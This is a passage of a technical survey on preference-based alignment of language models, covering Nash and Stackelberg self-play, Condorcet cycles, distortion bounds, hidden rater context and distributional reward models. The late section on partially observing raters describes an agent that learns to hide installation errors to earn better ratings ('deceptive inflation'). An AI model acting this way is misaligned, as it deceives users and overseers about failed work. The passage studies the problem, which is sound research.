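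Pásztor and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, named after an economic model in which one firm moves first. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it before trying to write a better one. The Follower has an easier task than a Nash player because it only has to beat a response it can see. If three equally large groups of raters have the preferences of the Condorcet paradox, the Follower always answers with the response that beats the previous one. A user who rejects two answers therefore sees all three options. Three independent draws from the Nash policy would include that user's favourite only 70% of the time.

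In an experiment with a model of half a billion parameters, the Leader was about as good as a Nash policy trained with Munos and colleagues' method, and both beat a policy trained on a reward about 61% of the time. The Follower's answers beat the Nash policy's 59% of the time, but required generating two responses. The same preference model provided the training signal and the evaluation. In a larger test with 8 billion parameters, the Follower's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45%, compared with 35% for the Leader. But the Follower was less accurate at following instructions that a program can check, scoring 62% compared with 72%.

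*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* trains a policy against several opponents at once, and in the main version these are earlier copies of the policy itself. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 48.0% for the best two-player method and 45.6% for DPO. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller. Wu and colleagues motivate the method with non-transitive preferences, but the labels in the main experiment came from a conventional reward model. Such a model gives each response a single score, which can't produce cyclic preferences, so the gains must have another cause, such as more stable training.

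If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a Nash policy and a fully optimised RLHF policy choose the same response, as Liu and colleagues prove for the case without penalties or ties. These experiments show that training on fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses works well. None of them shows both that people's preferences contain cycles that matter for training and that self-play handles those cycles better than a reward does.

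### When the answer is a lottery

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, some Nash policy always writes the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other response. A policy that always writes the Condorcet winner can't lose to any other policy, so it is a Nash policy. Conversely, if a Nash policy always writes the same response, no other response beats it, so without ties it must beat them all. If there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy has to randomise.

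They also calculate how often this happens when m raters each rank n responses, under the same model of rankings as in their theorem about cycles. With m fixed, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three raters this is 1/√n, so four times as many responses halve the probability. With an even number of raters it is 1/n. As with cycles, the result is about the majority in a small panel. In the whole population, the same ranking model always has a Condorcet winner as long as no two responses tie for the highest weight.

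Liu and colleagues see the lottery as an advantage, because a model that varies its answers can preserve minority preferences. But the Nash policy randomises because of cycles, not because a minority is large. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and there is no third option, the Nash policy always writes A, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. Even when there is a cycle, the lottery need not match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. By Pásztor and colleagues' formula, the Nash policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the 25% group gets its favourite more often than the 35% group does.

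Liu and colleagues show that the lottery includes only responses from a top group, each of which a majority prefers to every response outside the group. Still, Pásztor and colleagues point out that random answers are undesirable where users need consistency. A cycle in the raters' preferences should presumably not lead to conflicting advice for someone who asks the same medical question twice.

### Errors in the preference model

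A Nash policy is only as good as the preference model it is optimised against, and Pásztor and colleagues name this as a central limitation of both Nash and Stackelberg methods. Like a reward model, a pairwise preference model can be misspecified. Its judgements may depend on the order in which responses are shown, or be wrong for responses that raters never compared.

If every probability the preference model predicts is within ε of the oracle's, a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent under the model wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any opponent under the oracle. The error enters this bound linearly, whereas RLHF on a learned reward with a small β magnifies reward errors exponentially. But the predictions must be within ε for every pair of responses, including those that only an unusual opponent would write.

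The policy can change much more than its win rate. In the example with the divisive, solid and weak responses, suppose the model wrongly predicts that C beats A 55% of the time, when it really wins 45%. This error creates a cycle, and the computed policy writes A 82% of the time and B and C 9% each. Its true win rate against A is still 49%, so it is almost optimal by the standard of the game. But the policy gives one user in eleven C, which 95% of raters consider worse than B.

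Even with a perfect preference model, a Nash policy guarantees only that no rival beats it more than half the time. In Liu and colleagues' example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with only 51% to 53% of the vote. The Nash policy always gives the fourth response. Those narrow majorities might reflect a slight improvement for nearly everyone, or a slight improvement for half the users and serious harm to the rest. Every win counts the same in the game, however much the rater cares, so the policy can lose a great deal of average utility, a loss that distortion measures.

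## What a preference probability leaves out

A developer who knows the oracle exactly for every pair of responses and optimises against it without error can still produce a model that serves people badly. In a preference probability, a choice by someone who barely cares counts as much as a choice by someone whose livelihood depends on the answer.

### Two populations that no method can tell apart

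Give every rater a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and let each rater follow a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness η:

P(the rater prefers y to y') = σ( η [u(y) − u(y')] ).

With η = 5, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

In the first population, 10% of raters have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for response B. The other 90% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.044 for B. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses it 44.5% of the time, so A wins

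0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.445 = 50%

of comparisons. The average utility is 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B.

The second population has A and B swapped in everyone's utilities. B is now the better response on average, but A still wins exactly half the time. If each rater gives one comparison, the labels have the same distribution in both populations. No training method can distinguish the two populations from these labels, whatever its loss function, so a policy that favours the better response in one population favours the worse response in the other.

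Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who always choose the response with the higher utility. Their example has two cases. In the first, B is worth 3 more than A to half the raters and 1 less to the rest. In the second, B is worth 1 more to half and 3 less to the rest. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but B has the higher average utility in the first and A has the higher average in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for every link function that isn't linear. The comparisons give the average of F over raters' utility differences, and a developer can't turn that into the average difference without knowing how the differences vary.

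DPO has the same problem. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains, the policy that is best for average utility has margins that match average utility differences. When raters differ, the probability of a label depends on more than that average, so DPO can no longer replace rewards with margins.

### How much average utility a method can lose

A method may still do reasonably well without identifying the best response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that every rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same η, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. They analyse one prompt at a time, with a finite list of responses.

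Their lower bound uses a population like the one above, but with many responses. A small minority loves one special response, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others to it. Every pair splits 50-50, so a method that sees one comparison per rater can only guess which response is special, and it will usually guess wrong. As the minority shrinks, the ratio between the best average utility and the rest approaches

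D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at zero, so many tiny preferences affect the win rate more than a few strong ones with the same total utility.

The Nash policy matches this bound exactly, and the proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ( η(u − v) ) − ½ ≤ (η/4) [ u − v / D(η) ].

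Let u be a rater's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v the same rater's utility for a response from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over raters and responses, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which can't be negative because no policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time. The right side therefore can't be negative either, so the best average utility is at most D(η) times the Nash policy's. The argument also works under a KL constraint, as long as both policies satisfy it.

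If RLHF fits each response's reward separately, uses independently drawn pairs and has no KL constraint, the trained policy outputs the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy's distortion is at most D(η)² and, for large η, at least about η.

| Rater sharpness η | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of the Nash policy | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
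|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Sharper raters make the guarantee worse because raters' mistakes carry information about how strong preferences are. A rater who sometimes picks the worse response does so more often when the gap between the two responses is small. A perfectly consistent rater never makes these mistakes, so their choices don't show how large the gap is.

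These ratios can make the losses look larger than they are. With two responses and η = 5, the better response has 2.5 times the average utility of the other, but the difference is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave the comparisons unchanged but lower the ratio to about 1.1.

### Why a KL constraint can make RLHF much worse

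Under a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three responses, and a version with η = 5 looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

A beats B in 71% of comparisons and has 6.5 times B's average utility. But B beats C slightly more often than A does, because B's few supporters care a great deal. If C appears 10,000 times as often as A or B in the comparison distribution μ, the fitted rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, so B gets the higher reward.

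This would be harmless if the policy could write C, which has by far the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy π_ref writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. A KL limit of log 2 lets the trained policy switch entirely to A or to B, but not to C. The RLHF policy therefore writes B. The Nash policy writes A, because it depends on how A and B compare with each other.

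The loss grows quickly with η. With η at 10, the majority's utility for A lowered to 0.1, and the minority reduced to one rater in 5,000, A has 500 times B's average utility, yet B still gets the higher reward if C is common enough in the data.

The failure comes from the mismatch between μ and π_ref. The reward model is most accurate on comparisons with C, but the policy has to choose between A and B. A developer could create this mismatch by collecting comparisons of a strong model's answers and using them to train a weaker model that can't write such answers. If the comparisons came from the reference policy, nearly all of them would compare A with B, and A would get the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues also show that when the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, no function of η limits RLHF's distortion.

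In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. Let B_max be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and π_ref. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to η · B_max, up to logarithmic factors. If μ and π_ref are the same, the distortion is proportional to η, so RLHF is as good as the Nash policy up to a constant factor. According to the paper's plain-language summary, RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

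The two results are compatible because an exponential loss requires an enormous mismatch. In the example with η = 5, the reference policy must give C a probability below about 10^(−29) for the policy to favour B ten to one without also writing C often. Taking the natural logarithm reduces even a factor of 10^29 to about 67.

However, such mismatches are common for whole responses. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, which implies a B_max of at least 456, and a distortion bound in the hundreds or thousands guarantees almost nothing. The reply is therefore most reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's current responses.

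### Guarantees for groups

Average utility can be high even when one group of users does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on what the developer knows about a user, such as settings or custom instructions. If half the users value only response A and half only response B, any policy that is the same for all users gives an average utility of one half, while a policy that can depend on each user's type achieves 1.

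Groups usually overlap, so a developer can't just compute a separate Nash policy for each one, because someone who is both a nurse and a beginner in programming can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of K groups separately could create 2^K learning problems with little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, instead learns one policy that no fixed policy beats much more than half the time within any group. The proof for the Nash policy then applies to each group, which gets the distortion bound D(η) relative to its own best fixed policy.

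The algorithm needs one comparison per rater. The total number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so a guarantee for a group that makes up 5% of raters takes about 20 times as many comparisons as a guarantee for everyone. A group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to write.

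Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group lost about 7% of the achievable utility under GLHF (an average distortion of 1.08) and 22% under an ordinary Nash policy (1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among texts, and the method helps only if the developer has identified the relevant groups in advance.

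### Hidden context

Developers often don't know which differences between raters matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

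Suppose that 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 1. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.12 but loses 80% of comparisons. A Nash policy would also leave the grant out. The hidden context is the users' income, which the reward model isn't given.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, for raters who always choose the response with the higher utility, the Borda score replaces each utility with a percentile, the share of responses that the rater likes less, and then averages over raters. This loses strength of preference, because an answer that is life-changing for one rater can have the same percentile as an answer that is only marginally better than the others for another rater. They caution that a policy that maximises average utility instead may cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

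Under mild conditions, the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context only adds random noise to each utility, independently and with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution requirement because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of response.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the model predicts

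P(y ≻ y') = Φ( [m(y) − m(y')] / √( s(y)² + s(y')² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that raters disagree about has win rates closer to 50% than its mean alone would suggest, and the model accounts for this with a larger s(y). Another version learns a probability for each of ten score levels. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low percentile of the distribution, which penalises responses that some raters may strongly dislike.

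The team tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the reward model and used it to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied with the request. The table shows how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched human raters' helpfulness judgments on ordinary prompts.

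| Reward model | Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

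Ranking by the first percentile of the ten-level version roughly halved the ordinary model's preference for harmful answers but lowered accuracy by two points. The method also detected the mixture of labels. With the normal version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all labels were about helpfulness, 77% when all were about harmlessness, and only 53% when the two were mixed.

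In the original data, the prompt was usually enough to determine which standard the raters had applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore made the problem harder by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard. They tested only reward models, without training a chatbot on them. The experiment shows that hidden context can cause this weakness, but not how much it contributed to jailbreaks of real chatbots in 2023.

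The method can't recover strength of preference in the hardest cases either. In Gölz and colleagues' lower-bound example, preferences split evenly on every pair of responses. Equal means then fit the data perfectly whatever the standard deviations are, so the fit can't identify the response that the minority loves.

Much of the later work tries to learn whose preferences differ. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each group. Other methods they describe estimate an individual user's reward from a handful of comparisons by assuming that it combines a few shared components. They also mention the concern that personalised models may reinforce what users already believe.

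### What richer data would identify

A forced choice can hide the absence of a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) calculates which mixes of rater preferences could produce a given win rate if raters without a preference choose at random. If y wins 70% of comparisons, as many as 60% of raters may have no preference. In that case, half of them (30% of all raters) pick y by chance, and the other 40% of raters prefer it. Letting raters abstain would reveal this indifference.

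Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish inconsistent people from a divided population, and it also measures how divided the population is. Suppose a choice of y counts as +1 and a choice of y' as −1, and τ is the variance between raters in their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater's two answers disagree, is exactly τ/2. A developer needs both abstentions and repeated answers to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the model's responses or ask users what they want.

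However, repeated answers don't necessarily reveal strength of preference. If each rater in the two populations from the start of this section compares A and B twice, without remembering the first answer, 27.7% of raters in each population choose A both times. A third comparison distinguishes the populations, because 17.7% of raters choose A all three times in the population where the minority loves A, compared with 15.4% in the other.

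*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches the seemingly contradictory result that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The paper represents each response y by a feature vector φ(y) and each rater by a weight vector θ, so that the rater's utility is θ · φ(y). It also assumes that every θ has length 1 and that, for any direction q, the developer can construct a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction.

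To see why this works, suppose we ask each rater about a random direction q and record q if the rater prefers the first response and −q otherwise. For a rater with weights θ, the parts of the record perpendicular to θ cancel on average, leaving a fixed multiple of θ. The average record over all raters therefore determines the population's average weights, and with them the average utility of every response.

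The contradiction is resolved by the model's assumption that all raters' weight vectors have the same length, meaning that everyone cares equally strongly overall. The earlier examples were chosen to violate this assumption. If one rater's weight vector were twice as long as another's in the same direction, the two would give the same answers, and the calculation would count them equally.

One comparison per rater also can't show how unequally a response affects people. Suppose half the raters in one population want long answers and half want short ones, while in another population half want formal answers and half want informal ones. In both populations, every comparison the raters have a view on splits 50-50, but a long answer divides only the first population. Halpern and colleagues give a related example, in which one response has a utility of 2 for everyone and another has a utility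 of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the rest. The average utilities are equal, but a developer who cares about inequality would choose the first response. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. One comparison is also enough if raters indicate whether their preference is strong.

Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that the utilities of a randomly chosen rater follow a joint normal distribution. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are. But if A and B are near-copies, so that anyone who likes one likes the other, C wins half the time when raters choose among all three. C would win only a third of the time if the three utilities were independent and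 equally variable. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices can identify the means and correlations, up to an arbitrary zero point and scale, whereas pairwise comparisons can't.

Knowing the correlations helps to predict what a particular user will like, but it doesn't help a passionate minority. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the response with the higher average utility always wins a majority. This rules out cases where a minority's strong preferences outweigh the majority's weaker ones.

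Response times may help show how strong a rater's preference is when choices alone don't. Halpern and colleagues point to recent work that uses them this way. In common models of decision-making, people decide faster when the gap between the options is larger. With chatbot answers, a developer would have to separate this effect from the effects of text length and the rater's reading speed.

Comparing the strength of different people's preferences always requires an extra assumption. A rater with sharpness 5 and a utility gap of 1 behaves exactly like one with sharpness 10 and a gap of 0.5, however many comparisons they make. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving everyone the same η, and Ge and colleagues by giving all weight vectors the same length. These assumptions may be reasonable, but we can't test them with comparison data.

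### Raters who can't see everything

In the Pell Grant example, the user knows something that the reward model doesn't. The opposite happens when a model does things that the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues (2024) study this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their theory, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. An oracle built from such judgements describes how good the model's behaviour looks to the rater.

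One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 1, a failure that the user can see is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because the user finds out too late. An agent that shows the full log has an average value of 0.5, and the rater judges it correctly. An agent that hides errors always produces a short, clean log. If the rater believes that a clean log means success 90% of the time, it looks worth

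0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

although its true average value is 0. Training on the rater's comparisons therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. A rater who knew how this agent behaved would value the clean log at 0, and hiding errors would no longer pay.

Lang and colleagues prove that there are only two ways for such training to go wrong. Let J be a policy's true average value, and J_obs its average value as raters judge it. Then

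J_obs = J + (average overestimate) − (average underestimate).

If training finds a policy that looks at least as good as the truly best one but has a lower J, then the raters must overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, or underestimate it less. The first case is called deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. The second is called overjustification. An agent might waste time producing detailed logs to convince a rater who would otherwise undervalue its work.

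A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each observation can sometimes recover the true values. In the example, raters value the full log of a success at 1, the log of a visible failure at 0 and the clean log at 0.8. Since 0.8 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × h, the value h of a hidden failure must be −1. In general, the rater's judgement of each observation is a weighted average of the true values of everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues show that the developer can solve for these values, up to a constant, unless two different reward functions would lead to the same judgements of every observation. If raters never saw the full log of a success, for example, the developer would have too few equations to work out h.

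This correction is sensitive to errors about what raters believe. If the developer thought raters associated a clean log with success 85% of the time instead of 90%, the calculation would give h = −0.33. To use the recovered values in training, the developer also needs to know which installations really failed.

*RLHS* (2025) instead tries to improve the rater's judgement. With ordinary feedback, raters predict how useful a response will be, and the response itself can influence that prediction. RLHS simulates the consequences first and collects feedback afterwards. In its experiments, this served users' underlying utility better than immediate feedback from an AI judge. The approach depends on an accurate simulation, which is hardest to ensure for consequences that nobody foresees.

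### Preferences as a target and as evidence

A rater provides only a choice, even if they see everything and care exactly as much as everyone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that choices are the wrong target. It rejects what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that aligning an AI system means satisfying them.

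One objection is that people form preferences from values and reasons, which a preference probability leaves out. A rater may prefer a frank answer about a diagnosis because it is honest or because it is short. Both reasons produce the same label, but they support different answers to the next question.

Some values may not be comparable on a single scale. A rater might find one answer more honest and another kinder, without thinking either is better overall. This differs from a tie, since a small improvement to one answer would break a tie but might not settle this choice. A rating form that forces a choice records a preference anyway, and a reward model turns it into a number.

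Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that rational choice theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Under that theory, a preference for a cruel joke counts as much as a preference for a correct dose of medicine. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

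The best reply accepts much of this but keeps preferences as evidence. People often prefer an answer because it is good, and can recognise that it is good without being able to say why, even if satisfying a preference is not what makes it good. The proposed standards also need such evidence, both to establish which standards people would accept and to check whether a particular answer meets them. One way to get it is to ask raters which of two answers better fits the standard, but that question defines another preference oracle, with the same issues of cycles, coverage and the choice of pairs.

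A developer who only wants to win comparisons can treat every 70% preference alike, but one who treats preferences as evidence should weigh them by what the raters could see, whether they had a view at all, and how much was at stake for them. This requires information from outside the comparisons, such as later outcomes or the raters' circumstances. For example, a developer who knew which students depended on the Pell Grant could keep telling them about it, even if 80% of users preferred to read something else.
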